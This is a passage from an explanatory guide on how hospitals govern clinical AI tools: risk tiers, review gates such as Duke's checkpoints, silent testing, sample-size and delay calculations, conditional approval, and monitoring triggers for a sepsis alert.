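|---|---|---|
| Worst plausible harm | A long wait or a rushed visit | Death after a missed infection |
| Likelihood | Wrong predictions are common, serious harm is rare | Some missed cases are almost certain |
| Starting tier | Low | High |
| Can staff catch an error? | Yes, both patients turn up | False alarms yes, missed cases often no |
| Patients affected | 4,000 appointments a week | Every admitted patient |
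| Can staff undo it? | Usually, by rebooking | Not if treatment comes too late |
| Autonomy | Suggests a slot, and a clerk books it | Alerts a nurse, and a doctor decides |
| Final tier | Medium, because of the numbers | High |

The predictor gets a privacy and security check, a test on last year's appointments, and approval from one reviewer outside the scheduling team. It doesn't need silent testing or a vote of the full committee. The test should compare results across groups of patients. People who have missed appointments because they have no car will tend to get high scores, so the tool could keep giving the longest waits to the patients who found it hardest to come.

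The sepsis alert gets the same security check and comparison between groups, along with much more scrutiny. Lawyers ask whether the FDA regards it as a device. Nurses and doctors look at who will receive the alerts and whether they have time to respond. The hospital validates the model on its own patients, tests it without showing clinicians the alerts, and writes a fallback workflow. The full committee then votes.

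Suppose an update lets the predictor cancel appointments by itself, and the chemotherapy clinic starts using it. A wrong prediction could then delay cancer treatment with no clerk to question it, so the product now belongs in the high tier. The hospital will notice only if the new clinic and the new permission each require a change to the inventory entry.

The definition of "clinical" also affects which tools are reviewed. A hospital that counted only diagnostic tools as clinical would never have reviewed the predictor. UW Health's committee covers tools for patient access and resource allocation as well as diagnosis, but leaves out financial models with no clear link to care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will get paid.

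### Bryan Health and University Hospitals

Bryan Health relies on a group of people instead of a formula to triage proposals. Its Data and AI Governance Workgroup consists of leaders from five smaller workgroups: clinical, information technology and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics. Together, the leaders decide whether each proposal needs full review in all five areas. Each workgroup has written its own 12-question assessment, so a full review has 60 questions. The leaders then combine the answers into a risk profile for the implementation team.

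Five kinds of expert see a proposal before anyone decides how closely to examine it. This is useful because a security specialist might exempt a scheduling tool from full review when a quality nurse would question it. But the triage decision is also the weak point, because if a tool avoids full review, reviewers may never ask the questions that would have revealed its problem. Joyce and colleagues don't give the criteria that Bryan uses. A hospital copying the model could fully review a random sample of the tools it had exempted, to see how often the triage was wrong.

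University Hospitals in Cleveland planned three approval channels for 2026, as its chief information officer, Robert Eardley, explained in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*. Uses with no material risk would be approved automatically, applications from known and trusted vendors would get a quick review, and higher-risk tools would get a comprehensive evaluation.

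Automatic approval is sensible for a tool that tidies up meeting notes, for example, as long as it must still be listed in the inventory. The middle, quick channel is more doubtful because it sorts tools by who made them. A hospital may have good reason to trust a familiar vendor's security and contracts, but that is little evidence that a particular model works. Epic is a very well-known vendor, yet outside studies found that its first sepsis model performed much worse than the company had reported. A sepsis alert from a trusted vendor would seem to qualify for both the quick channel and the comprehensive one, and the choice should depend on its risk.

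UW Health's committee doesn't necessarily oversee AI in an FDA-approved device if the hospital can't modify the model and its performance is already well characterised, as with software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. This exemption saves work, but a hospital can still decline to use a model it can't modify. Some devices will have good enough evidence, but many have no clinical study in the public record, so someone would have to check the evidence before applying the exemption.

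### Uses refused outright

Health systems rule out some AI uses before sorting tools for review. Leaders at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other systems still won't deploy AI for certain uses, according to Bruce (2026), in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy*. With a standing refusal, nobody spends time on a review whose outcome is already decided, and vendors and staff know not to propose those uses.

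A ban on a use of AI works better if it names the prohibited action rather than a type of product, because a rule against "chatbots" would become outdated as the software changed. Utah's ban on dose changes by Doctronic's system would still apply if the company changed models. A hospital could similarly bar software from changing a dose without a clinician's order.

Hospitals should also distinguish rejecting a tool from delaying it. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Columbus, Ohio, is delaying deployment of connectors for Copilot and ChatGPT until it finishes security work on its shared files, its chief information officer said in Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*. That delay has a clear end point. Permanent bans should have a date for reconsideration too, because a use that was reckless with 2024 models may be reasonable with 2027 models.

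### Defining the scope of a general-purpose model

A general-purpose language model is hard to classify because it can do almost anything with text. VA rated its ambient scribe as high-impact, so the federal minimum practices apply to it. It did not give that rating to its two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, but VA's inspectors found that staff were using them for much the same work. Of 135 prompts (instructions to the model) that staff had shared in an internal app, 79 were clinical, and 56 of those were for writing clinical notes.

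VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to a search engine and said users were responsible for how they used them. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". This is partly reasonable, because no committee can review every question a doctor types. But the comparison is weak because, as the inspectors pointed out, a search engine finds pages that already exist, whereas a chat tool writes new text, which can go straight into a patient's record. The inspectors asked the department to define which clinical uses are allowed. It agreed in principle and set a target date of April 2027.

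The way out is to approve tasks instead of the model. Eto and colleagues want a scope statement to answer four questions, and although they wrote them for research, the questions suit a hospital's chat tool just as well. For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the answers might be:

- **What does it do?** It drafts a summary from the notes of one hospital stay.
- **For whom?** Doctors on adult general medicine wards.
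- **In what setting?** The hospital's own version of the model, on hospital computers.
- **Within what boundaries?** It doesn't calculate doses or suggest diagnoses, and the doctor checks the drug list against the chart before signing.

Joyce and colleagues make the deployment team responsible for defining the range of uses and assessing safety across that whole range. This gives the team a good reason to keep it small, since every extra use means more testing.

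Enforcing the scope is hard because a text box accepts any question. A hospital can turn an approved task into a button with a fixed, tested prompt behind it, and give that button its own inventory entry and risk tier. Fixing the prompt is useful because studies cited by VA OIG found that wording plays a critical part in errors. For the open text box, staff need instructions more specific than "use AI responsibly". Judy Molenaar, the security chief at Surescripts, described rules specifying which models employees can use, for which purposes and in which environments. Some staff will still ask the discharge tool about doses, but the hospital will at least have told them not to and will know which uses it has tested.

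### When a deployment counts as research

Some deployments also go to an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that protects research participants. A federal rule, cited in Marywood University's policy, bars officials from approving research that the IRB has not approved. Many AI committees lack this kind of authority.

The rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge, as quoted in University of Illinois' *Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement (QA/QI)*. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives hospitals four questions to ask in order. Does the project involve research? Does the research involve human subjects? Does it qualify for an exemption? If not, does HHS conduct or support it, or has the institution otherwise committed to following the rules?

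Many AI deployments fall outside the rules at the first question. According to HHS guidance quoted in the University of Illinois' *Quality Improvement/Quality Assurance (QI/QA)*, the rules don't apply to a project whose only purposes are to put a practice in place to improve care and to collect data on how that went for clinical, practical or administrative reasons. The hospital is doing quality improvement if it switches on its sepsis alert everywhere and counts how often nurses respond. It would be doing research if it switched the alert on in a randomly chosen half of its wards to find out, for the benefit of other hospitals, whether such alerts save lives.

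Many projects fall between quality improvement and research. University Hospitals reproduces an HHS example in which a project introduces an untested intervention both to improve care and to gather scientific evidence on how well it works. Such a project may count as research, and quite a few AI launches fit that description. A plan to publish the results does not settle whether a project is research, as HHS explained in *OHRP posts new FAQs online* (2009). The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *IRB Quality Improvement* lists several signs of research, including randomisation, a fixed protocol, funding from a company with a commercial interest, and more than minimal risk to participants.

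As a result, a hospital that tests its sepsis alert carefully, on half its wards, needs the IRB's approval, while a hospital that turns the same alert on for everybody may not. Hospitals do need the exemption, because they change their procedures all the time and couldn't function if each change needed an ethics review. But the exemption depends on a project's purpose, regardless of how dangerous the project is. A deployment team in a hurry also has an incentive to label its project quality improvement, so someone outside the team should decide whether it is.

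An IRB can stop a research project after it starts by suspending or terminating its approval. It may do so if the investigators don't follow the IRB's requirements, or if the research has been associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. Under eCFR's *§ 46.113 Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, the IRB must give its reasons and promptly tell the investigator, the institution's officials and the head of the relevant federal department or agency. FDA regulations give IRBs the same power, according to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 9-3*.

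The IRB's power covers only the study. Eto and colleagues divide AI research into three stages: the model learns from existing data, then it produces outputs that nobody acts on, and finally its outputs influence real decisions. The IRB's scrutiny increases at each stage. Once the tool is released into routine care, the institution's governance bodies take over all responsibility, so the IRB can't switch off the sepsis alert if it starts missing cases a year later.

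Eto and colleagues report that more than 21 institutions have adopted or adapted this framework. They criticise an earlier set of IRB questions from VA because there was evidence that reviewers found it easy to use, but not that it protected anyone better. Their own evidence has the same limitation, since it consists mainly of adoptions, grateful comments and reports that reviewers felt more confident.

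A tool can go unreviewed at the handover, particularly if the research team assumes that the IRB's approval still covers it. At UW Health, the AI committee learns of any software that IT builds for research and works with the IRB so that one of them oversees every AI application. The AI committee oversees quality-improvement projects, and it may be the only body that reviews those tools before they reach patients.

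## Placing reviews before go-live

An AI committee can review a tool at any point between the first proposal and the day clinicians see the tool's output. Early on, the committee can still change what the tool is for, who supplies it and what the contract says, but it has little evidence. The evidence is much better later, but by then the hospital has spent money and staff have made plans.

Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying a sepsis alert. In January, before the hospital has signed anything, the committee can ask whether late recognition is really the problem. An alert won't help if nurses already spot sepsis in time but patients then wait two hours for antibiotics. The committee can also send the team to look at another vendor. But its only information about the alert's accuracy comes from the company selling it. By October the hospital has tested the alert on its own patients and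 found that it misses a third of cases on the surgical wards. It has also paid for a three-year licence and trained 400 nurses. The committee can still say no, but refusing now would waste that work and embarrass the colleagues who did it.

Money already spent on a tool probably influences the committee's vote, because members have to keep working with the deployment team afterward. It shouldn't, since using a bad tool won't recover the money.

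A hospital can avoid part of this problem by setting several gates, points a tool may not pass without a recorded decision, and asking a narrower question at each. Every gate adds a wait and some paperwork. Gates help only if everyone understands that passing one allows the next piece of work to start but does not guarantee approval at the following gate.

### What each gate can decide

| Gate | What the committee knows | What it can still change | Question to settle |
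|---|---|---|---|
| Before the team fixes the problem | Incident reports, complaints, how care works now | The purpose, or whether to use AI at all | Would a prediction or a draft actually help? |
| Before the contract | The vendor's figures, published studies, other hospitals' experience | The vendor, the price, the terms | Could the hospital test, limit and stop this tool? |
| Before silent testing | Results on the hospital's past records | The alert threshold, the data feeds | Are the results good enough to justify connecting live data? |
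| Before limited use | Results on new patients, with the output hidden | Who sees the output and what they do with it | Is it safe to show some clinicians? |
| Before general use | How clinicians responded at the first site | How far and how fast the tool spreads | Did care improve? |

*From model failure to system harm* puts its first gate before anyone trains a model, because a project with a badly chosen purpose can pass every later gate. This first gate asks for a clinical justification of whatever the model will predict. For example, a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients might choose a model that predicts spending, because spending is easy to measure. That model will rate people who can't get appointments as healthy. An accuracy test won't reveal the mistake if it also scores the predictions against spending.

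The contract review determines whether later reviews can work. If the vendor won't let the hospital run the tool for two months with its output hidden from clinicians, or export its predictions, there will be no silent test to review. CommonSpirit got a second chance to press its scribe vendor at renewal, but a hospital with a three-year licence may have to wait up to three years for that chance.

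When a tool reaches limited use, the committee should approve how it will be used and managed, as well as the software itself. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives a usable list of what to approve: the intended use, eligible patients, prohibited uses, the data the tool depends on, the clinical owner, the monitoring measures and how often someone reviews them, the route for reporting incidents, and the procedure for updates. Joyce and colleagues would add training requirements, including formal credentials for users of high-risk tools, and would fix the thresholds for drift and errors at this stage. Setting thresholds before launch is sensible because a team that sets them later already knows which ones its tool would fail and could avoid them.

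Some tools need fewer than five meetings. For the low-risk scheduling predictor in the earlier example, one reviewer could decide on the purpose and the contract together, then review the test results once.

### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health in North Carolina has one of the best-documented systems of review gates. It started in January 2021 as Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, and was managing 52 models by the time *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) described it.

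According to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*, teams must first register every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, including simple scoring formulas as well as machine learning. The programme sorts registered tools by whether their logic comes from statistical analysis of data, the judgment of clinical experts, or an accepted standard of care. Reviewers ask for every input and its weight in a formula that experts wrote, so that a clinician can check the reasoning. For a statistical model, they ask for the vendor's documentation and a justification for the threshold Duke has chosen.

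A tool then goes through four phases. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* explains that the team tests the tool on past data during model development and runs it on live data during silent evaluation. Duke Health now calls the remaining two phases "demonstration" and "deployment". Hasan and Sendak's *Organizational Governance of AI* describes checkpoints at the transitions between phases and at regular intervals once a tool is in use. Reviewers judge each phase against the same five principles: transparency and accountability; clinical value and safety; fairness and equity; usability, reliability and adoption; and regulatory compliance.

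Duke also has a fast track. Its draft forms from May 2024 list the evidence for each checkpoint. The table draws on Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint*, *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* and *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (all 2024).

| Fast-track checkpoint | Evidence that the tool performs | Evidence about its use |
|---|---|---|
| Impact Potential | Results on past patients, with a review of a small sample of charts; for an outside product, published studies and a plan for local validation | A diagram of the new workflow, screenshots, and what clinicians will do with each output |
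| Real-World Readiness | Results on new patients, another small chart review, a check for missing data | Training materials, a fact sheet for users, a monitoring plan, criteria for updating or retiring the tool |
| Sustained Impact | A monitoring report on live performance and the effect on care | Adoption figures, and any changes to the tool or the decisions it supports |

Even on the fast track, a team needs results on new patients before clinical use, and an FDA-cleared product needs results from Duke's own test environment. The track is faster because it accepts brief summaries and small samples. Asking for retirement criteria before launch is also a good idea, because the team has to write them before anyone depends on the tool.

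The forms call their contents "potential supportive evidence", so a team can argue that a given item doesn't apply. They also set no pass marks and don't define which tools qualify for the fast track. A deployment team with a launch date will want its tool to qualify, so somebody outside the team should decide whether it does.

### Who votes at Duke, and what has changed

Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists 14 leaders, although the membership may have changed. The chairs are a vice dean for data science and the chief health information officer. Others come from nursing, surgery, the university's legal office and the institutional review board. Three subcommittees handle regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

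ABCDS appears to have decision-making authority. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* reports that the group "reviews, approves, and manages" models, and Hussein and colleagues call its checkpoints "regulatory stop points". But none of these accounts gives a voting rule, names anyone who can overrule the committee, or reports how many tools it has refused.

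One listed member, Suresh Balu, also belongs to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which builds clinical models. He probably knows more than most members about how such models fail. Duke's descriptions don't mention whether he steps out when the committee considers the institute's projects.

Duke has since formalized more of this process. Duke Health's *Webinar on Advancing Trustworthy AI in Our Clinical Practice* announces a system-wide AI Oversight Policy, a standard operating procedure, a "streamlined lifecycle" and a new platform called SAIGE. Duke Health developed SAIGE with Avanade, a technology consultancy, and teams use it to register tools before clinical use. The written policy matters more than the software because the committee can cite it when a team has gone ahead without the committee. The streamlining is harder to judge without knowing whether Duke removed a review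 gate or only some forms.

Another change affects purchased tools, which may not reach a committee until after someone has signed the contract. *Duke Health Tightens AI Governance, Scales Pilots* (2025) reports that Eric Poon, one of the committee's chairs, has described a single intake for all technology decisions, with extra oversight when AI is involved. If every purchase goes through that intake, reviewers can learn about a tool before the contract is signed.

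The gates can overlap in practice. Hundreds of people used Scout, Duke's record summariser, under a research protocol before its official launch. According to Duke's forms, reviewers may require a protocol approved by the institutional review board before clinical use. That board may therefore partly control the gate before limited use, leaving only the gate before general use entirely to the AI committee.

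### The Health AI Partnership's decision points

The Health AI Partnership is a collaboration of health systems and other organisations that Duke staff help to run. From interviews with people who adopt AI in healthcare, it identified eight decisions that organisations face, and Balu and Hasan (2025), in *Bridging the AI Digital Divide in the Safety Net*, were still teaching the same eight:

1. Choose a problem and decide how much it matters.
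2. Decide what an AI product would have to do to help solve it.
3. Choose the measures of success.
4. Design the new workflow.
5. Evaluate safety, effectiveness and equity in the intended setting, before clinical use.
6. Roll the product out and train people.
7. Monitor it.
8. Update it or take it out of use.

Five of the eight items on the partnership's list come before go-live. The list starts when there is only a problem, earlier than Duke's checkpoints, which start once there is an algorithm to register. The order is also useful because a team that has to choose its measure of success before the evaluation can't wait for the results and pick whichever measure looks best.

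The list of decision points covers what a hospital has to decide, but it doesn't give anyone the power to delay the project. Hasan and Sendak present a version that gives an AI committee this power, which they prepared for another institution after interviewing 12 of its staff. The committee decides which products need full oversight, then votes on whether a tool may go on to testing with new patients, whether it may enter clinical use, and whether it may stay in use.

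Under that scheme, the committee judges safety, accuracy, fairness, security and the workflow, while the department judges clinical need, budget and value for money. The committee can therefore refuse a tool because it is unsafe, but not because it is unneeded. This is defensible, since a department usually understands its own problems better than a central committee does. But one of the institution's technical staff had complained to the interviewers that "We're already jumping to the solution", and the scheme leaves the choice of problem with the same people who were doing that.

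Duke's innovation institute screens projects when it decides which ones to fund. Leaders set four or five priorities for each round, front-line staff propose problems and solutions that fit them, and reviewers choose about 20 projects for oral pitches. Leaders then select about ten. The institute has received more than 740 proposals and run a little over 90 projects, or roughly one for every eight proposals. Most of the others stop before anyone has written software or trained nurses, so little work is lost. This screening works only for tools that need the institute's money.

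### Testing on past records

Once a tool can be tested, the hospital can run it on its own old records, where it already knows what happened to the patients. The overall score doesn't show how badly the tool's mistakes would have hurt people, which is what a committee most needs to know. Joyce and colleagues also want the tool compared with what clinicians already do. A tool that catches 80% of cases is much better than nurses who catch 60% but worse than nurses who catch 90%.

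Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, have designed a way to examine the mistakes one at a time. Their model predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will come back positive. If the predicted chance is below 5%, it advises against taking the culture. A patient with a real infection could therefore go without the test.

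The team plans to run the model on several years of records from a 500-bed Dutch teaching hospital and pick out the patients with positive cultures whom the model scored below 5%. They will then remove samples probably contaminated by skin bacteria, and patients for whom doctors wouldn't use the model, such as those with a suspected heart-valve infection. Two reviewers will separately answer nine questions about each remaining case, including whether the patient would have received the wrong antibiotic or stopped treatment too soon, and whether doctors would have ordered unnecessary tests or missed the need to admit the patient. If the reviewers disagree widely, two independent specialists will help settle the case.

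Reviewing the missed infections is manageable because the model misses few. Schinkel and colleagues expect to review about 0.6% of cases, so a hospital with 10,000 past cultures would read about 60 charts. If most of the missed patients were already on the right antibiotic for another reason, the tool may be safe enough to take further. If they share a feature, such as a weak immune system, the committee can exclude patients with that feature.

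Schinkel and colleagues' method requires reviewers to imagine what would have happened without a test that the patient had. It can miss errors in rare diseases, and it ignores the harms of overtreatment. The researchers offer it as support for a go/no-go decision rather than a replacement for a randomised trial. They published the plan before they had any results.

### What silent testing reveals

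The next step is a silent test on live data. *DEPLOYR* describes such tests at Stanford, where several models ran whenever someone clicked a particular button in the live record system. Running the models at that moment matters because a laboratory result in last year's records may not have existed when a doctor needed the prediction.

A children's sepsis model that Hasan and Sendak describe shows how much a test on old records can miss. The team trained it on 17,491 hospital visits and checked it on 6,545 later ones, where its AUROC was an encouraging 0.862. They had also checked the data 389 times for completeness, format and plausibility. They expected about two alarms a day, but in the silent test the model raised 30, more than one for each of the roughly 24 daily visits. It flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

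The cause was label leakage, meaning the training data had contained the answer in a form that wouldn't exist in live use. When the team removed one processing step and retrained the model, the AUROC on old records fell only from 0.816 to 0.782. But another measure, which reflects how many of the alarms are correct, fell from 0.483 to 0.01. Nearly all of the model's apparent precision had come from the leak. The test was silent, so no nurse had to answer any of those alarms.

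Silent testing can also show that the patients have changed. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent run of an early version of a chest X-ray model at NYU Langone Health in New York between May 22 and June 24, 2020. The model predicted whether an emergency patient with COVID-19 would die, need a breathing tube or enter intensive care within 96 hours. Its AUROC over 375 exams was 0.717, not far below the 0.748 on earlier patients. But only 10.1% of the exams came before a deterioration, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test set. Deaths had been the most common event in the earlier data, at 43.1%, while admissions to intensive care made up 65.8% of events in the silent run.

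When fewer patients are sick, a much smaller share of a model's alerts can be correct, even if it ranks patients almost as well as before. Suppose an alert catches 70% of the patients who will deteriorate and wrongly flags 35% of the others. About 34% of its alerts would be correct at the earlier rate of deterioration, compared with about 18% at the rate in the silent run. Doctors who agreed on a threshold in April could therefore have found its alerts annoying by June.

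### What it can't reveal

A silent test can't show how clinicians will respond, because they never see the output. Shamout and colleagues list the lack of any intervention as a limitation of their silent test. Had doctors seen the X-ray model's scores, they might have ignored its warnings, or trusted a reassuring score and sent home a patient who needed to be admitted. Even an accurate alert won't help if it goes to a nurse who has six other patients and isn't authorized to order antibiotics.

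The results can also be hard to interpret because clinicians keep treating patients during the test. If the model flags a woman at noon and a doctor independently starts antibiotics at one, she may never develop full sepsis. The test would then count a useful warning as a false alarm.

Some tools can't run silently. A telephone agent such as Dora has to talk to patients, so the nearest equivalent is to run its calls alongside normal care, with clinicians still checking every patient. A scribe can produce notes that nobody files, but a doctor has to spend time comparing them with the real ones.

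### How many patients a test needs

The children's sepsis model was so badly wrong that the team could have noticed within days. Measuring the accuracy of a tool that mostly works takes far longer. Before the test starts, a committee should decide how long it will run.

Suppose a hospital expects its sepsis alert to catch 80% of cases and wants to know the true figure to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula for the number of true cases is

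n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d is the margin of error. With p = 0.80 and d = 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. These have to be patients who really have sepsis, because sensitivity depends only on them. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 246 / 0.05 = 4,920 patients.

The New York silent test had 38 deteriorations, so an estimate of 80% sensitivity would have had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Narrowing that margin to five points would have required a test of more than seven months at the same pace of 11 exams a day, and the pandemic would have changed again by then.

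A hospital can cut the requirement to 62 cases, or about 1,240 patients, by accepting a margin of ten points instead of five. But fairness checks require more patients. To estimate sensitivity to within five points in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients and has the same rate of disease, the hospital would need 49,200 patients in all. Few hospitals could do that for every group they care about, so they should say openly that a silent test of ordinary length can reveal a large gap between groups but can't rule out a moderate one.

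### What a delay costs

A longer test gives better evidence, but patients go without the tool while it runs.

A hospital plans to use a tool for 24 months. There is a 70% chance that the tool is good and prevents two serious harms a month, and a 30% chance that it is bad and causes five a month. A two-month silent test would show for certain which it is. If the hospital waits for the result, it gets 22 months of benefit from a good tool and switches off a bad one before it affects any patients. On average, waiting prevents 22 × 0.7 × 2 = 30.8 serious harms.

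If the hospital goes live at once, it gets the full 24 months of benefit and prevents an average of 24 × 0.7 × 2 = 33.6 harms. But the chance that the tool is bad adds an average of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 harms for each month that a bad tool would go undetected. Waiting is better if detection would take more than (33.6 − 30.8) / 1.5, or about 1.9 months.

The 24-month figure doesn't affect that result, because the hospital loses the same two months of benefit by waiting, however long it keeps the tool. The other assumptions matter a lot.

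| Assumption | Waiting is better if a bad tool would go undetected for more than |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.9 months |
| The tool has a 90% chance of being good | 7.2 months |
| A bad tool causes one harm a month instead of five | 9.3 months |
| The silent test takes six months | 5.6 months |
| The test misses one bad tool in five | 2.3 months |
| The test misses one bad tool in five and rejects one good tool in ten | 4.9 months |

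The last row matters for cautious committees because wrongly rejecting a good tool loses almost two years of benefit. A test that does this even occasionally is therefore much less attractive than one that occasionally passes a bad tool. In the example, a harm the tool causes counts as no worse than a harm it fails to prevent, but many doctors would disagree with that. If the hospital counts caused harms double, the break-even point falls to about four weeks.

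Detecting a bad tool by counting bad outcomes can take months. Suppose the hospital normally has about 40 harms of this kind a month, and a bad tool raises that to 45. Chance alone moves the monthly count up or down by about six, so nobody would notice the increase in the first month. The total excess would take more than six months to reach twice the random variation expected over the same period. The silent test is therefore clearly the better choice for a hospital that relies on counting bad outcomes. A hospital that never checked would have, on average, 2.4 more harms over the two years than if it had never bought the tool. Going live at once makes sense mainly for low-risk tools, or where somebody reads individual cases from the first day.

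### Conditional approval and phased rollout

Besides a full launch or a silent test, a committee can approve a tool for a limited time and require results before extending the approval. In the example, going live at once with a review after one month would prevent 33.6 − 1.5 = 32.1 harms on average, more than waiting would.

That works only if a month is long enough to recognise a bad tool, and outcomes accumulate too slowly to show this in a month. The conditions therefore need faster measures, such as the number of alarms a day, the share of alerts that nurses act on, and the missed cases found in a weekly sample of charts. The alarm count alone would have revealed the problem with the children's sepsis model almost at once.

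A phased rollout limits how many patients a bad tool can reach. Suppose the hospital switches the tool on for a tenth of its patients during the two months and runs it silently for the rest before deciding. The small group gains an average of 0.28 prevented harms if the tool is good and loses 0.3 if it is bad, so the total is 30.8, the same as for silent testing alone. The silent group provides the large number of patients needed to measure accuracy, and the live group shows whether and how clinicians respond to the alert, with almost no extra expected harm.

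The choice of the first ward can bias a pilot's results. Deployment teams like to start with enthusiasts, who will tolerate faults that a busier ward wouldn't and may respond to alerts faster. Stanford started its discharge-summary tool on a single 24-bed unit, which limits the risk but can't show how staff on other units would respond. A hospital could add a ward that didn't volunteer. Choosing wards at random would give the fairest comparison, but it might turn the project into research that needs ethics approval.

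An approval condition needs to be specific enough that a tool could fail it. A team can satisfy "approved subject to monitoring" just by monitoring, whatever the results. A better condition for the sepsis alert would read, "Approved for two medical wards until March 31. To continue, the alert must catch at least 75% of cases in a chart review, raise no more than ten alarms per ward per day, and get a response to at least half of them within 30 minutes." Utah's agreement with Doctronic set no such pass marks.

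*AEGIS* takes pass marks further by using thresholds to choose between four decisions: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. It compares each new version of the tool with a hard minimum for performance and a fixed reference result. Without the fixed reference, a tool that got slightly worse with every version could pass each time by being close to the last one. In a test on sepsis models, differences between hospitals led to a conditional approval, and a fall from the reference led to clinical review. Thresholds make decisions faster and harder to sway, but they don't measure whether the nurses on a ward have time for another alarm, so a committee still has to examine how the ward works.

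The committee also has to decide what happens if the results are late or poor. If the tool stays on until somebody votes to remove it, the deployment team gains by delivering the data slowly. Having the approval lapse on the date the results are due, with IT withdrawing access, gives the team a reason to deliver on time. But the ward must be able to work without the tool from that date, so the old way of spotting sepsis has to stay in place throughout the trial. A hospital that drops its hourly nurse checks in the first week to save staff time will find it very hard to let the approval lapse, whatever the results.

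## Watching a live tool and reopening the decision

Suppose the sepsis alert passes every approval gate and goes live across the hospital in January. The committee approved one version of the model for use with the data systems, patients and trained nurses the hospital had at the time. By December, the vendor has sent two updates, the laboratory has replaced an analyser, a cancer ward has opened, and the alert's clinical owner has moved to another city. Nobody has broken a rule, but the tool and the workflow no longer match what the committee reviewed.

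A tool can also become less accurate without anyone changing it. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a model that predicted which emergency patients would need admission, partly from their breathing rate and how they had arrived at the hospital. COVID-19 changed both, and the model's accuracy fell.

AUROC, the usual accuracy score, measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can miss a loss of calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk. El Arab and colleagues cite a review in which models lost calibration more often than they lost the ability to rank patients. For example, a model might still rank the sickest patients highest while predicting a 30% risk for a group in which only 15% fall ill. Its AUROC would stay the same, but far too many patients would cross the alert threshold.

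Moving a tool to new patients has a similar effect. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* gives the example of software that reads heart tracings for signs of a weak heart and recommends an ultrasound scan. A threshold that suits a referral clinic could overload the ultrasound service if family doctors start using the software, because so few of their patients have the condition.

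### Three reasons to review a tool again

A hospital can reopen its decision on a fixed date, when the tool or its use changes, or when a trigger (a measurement or event chosen in advance) shows a possible problem.

| Reason for review | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date, such as every January | Slow changes nobody was measuring, an owner who has left, a tool nobody uses | A fault that starts in February, until the following January |
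| Change to the tool or its use | Problems that a new version, data feed or ward might cause, before patients meet them | Changes in patients or habits that nobody announces |
| Trigger | A measurable fault, whatever its cause | Harm that nobody chose to measure |

Only the review of a change can happen before any patient is affected, but somebody has to tell the committee that the change is coming. A contract can require vendors to give notice of new versions. Changes inside the hospital are harder to catch, because a laboratory manager who orders a new analyser has no particular reason to think of the AI committee. Feng and colleagues suggest that the people monitoring AI join the hospital's mailing lists to hear about such plans. Their time might be better spent searching the inventory, which records each tool's input data, whenever the laboratory or the IT department schedules a change.

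The hospital needs a separate rule for staff turnover. Joyce and colleagues want it to reassign accountability when people change jobs. The personnel office could notify the committee when a clinical or technical owner resigns, so that alerts about the tool aren't emailed to someone who has left.

A tool's use can also spread without any change to its software. Clinicians using Duke's record summariser, Scout, can save an instruction as a reusable task and share it. Yeh and colleagues describe how Duke asks for more evidence as the number of users grows. One person may use a saved task freely, checking each result. For up to about five users, the task has to score above 85% on accuracy, completeness and relevance across at least five patients. For up to about 20, the local team evaluates at least 30 runs and sends the results to the institute that built Scout. Wider use needs approval from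 the governance body and continuing automated checks. Two of 752 saved tasks had reached this stage. Nobody has independently validated the thresholds, and five patients is a very small test, but the scheme does make wider use a reason for review.

Clinicians' checks on each output can't replace these reviews. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one AI-written report, from oversight of the system over many cases. The radiologist could correct every report perfectly and still not notice that the number of corrections had doubled over several months.

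### Writing a trigger

A usable trigger has six parts. For the sepsis alert, they might look like this:

| Part | Sepsis alert |
|---|---|
| Measure | The number of different inpatients with at least one alert, counted daily |
| Baseline | 10% of inpatients, from the silent test and the first eight weeks of use |
| Threshold | More than 58 patients in a day, with 400 inpatients |
| Who hears about it | The clinical and technical owners, with a copy to the committee's chair |
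| Deadline | A first look the same day and a written finding within three working days |
| If nobody acts | On the fourth day the chief medical officer must decide whether the alert stays on |

Deployment teams can easily stop after writing the first three parts, and the warning then goes to an inbox that nobody reads. They can't take the rest from published guidance. El Arab and colleagues found little standardisation of monitoring methods, action thresholds or corrective responses.

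The deadline starts an investigation, and many investigations will find nothing wrong with the tool. A jump in alerts could mean that the model has gone wrong, or that influenza has arrived and more patients are ill. A single death in which the tool may have played a part should reopen the decision without any statistical evidence, and so should a recall notice.

### Setting the limit

The threshold of 58 comes from a control chart, a graph that hospitals have long used to separate ordinary variation from a real change. Suppose 10% of 400 inpatients normally set off an alert each day. The expected number is

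400 × 0.10 = 40

and, if the patients are independent of each other, the standard deviation is

√(400 × 0.10 × 0.90) = √36 = 6.

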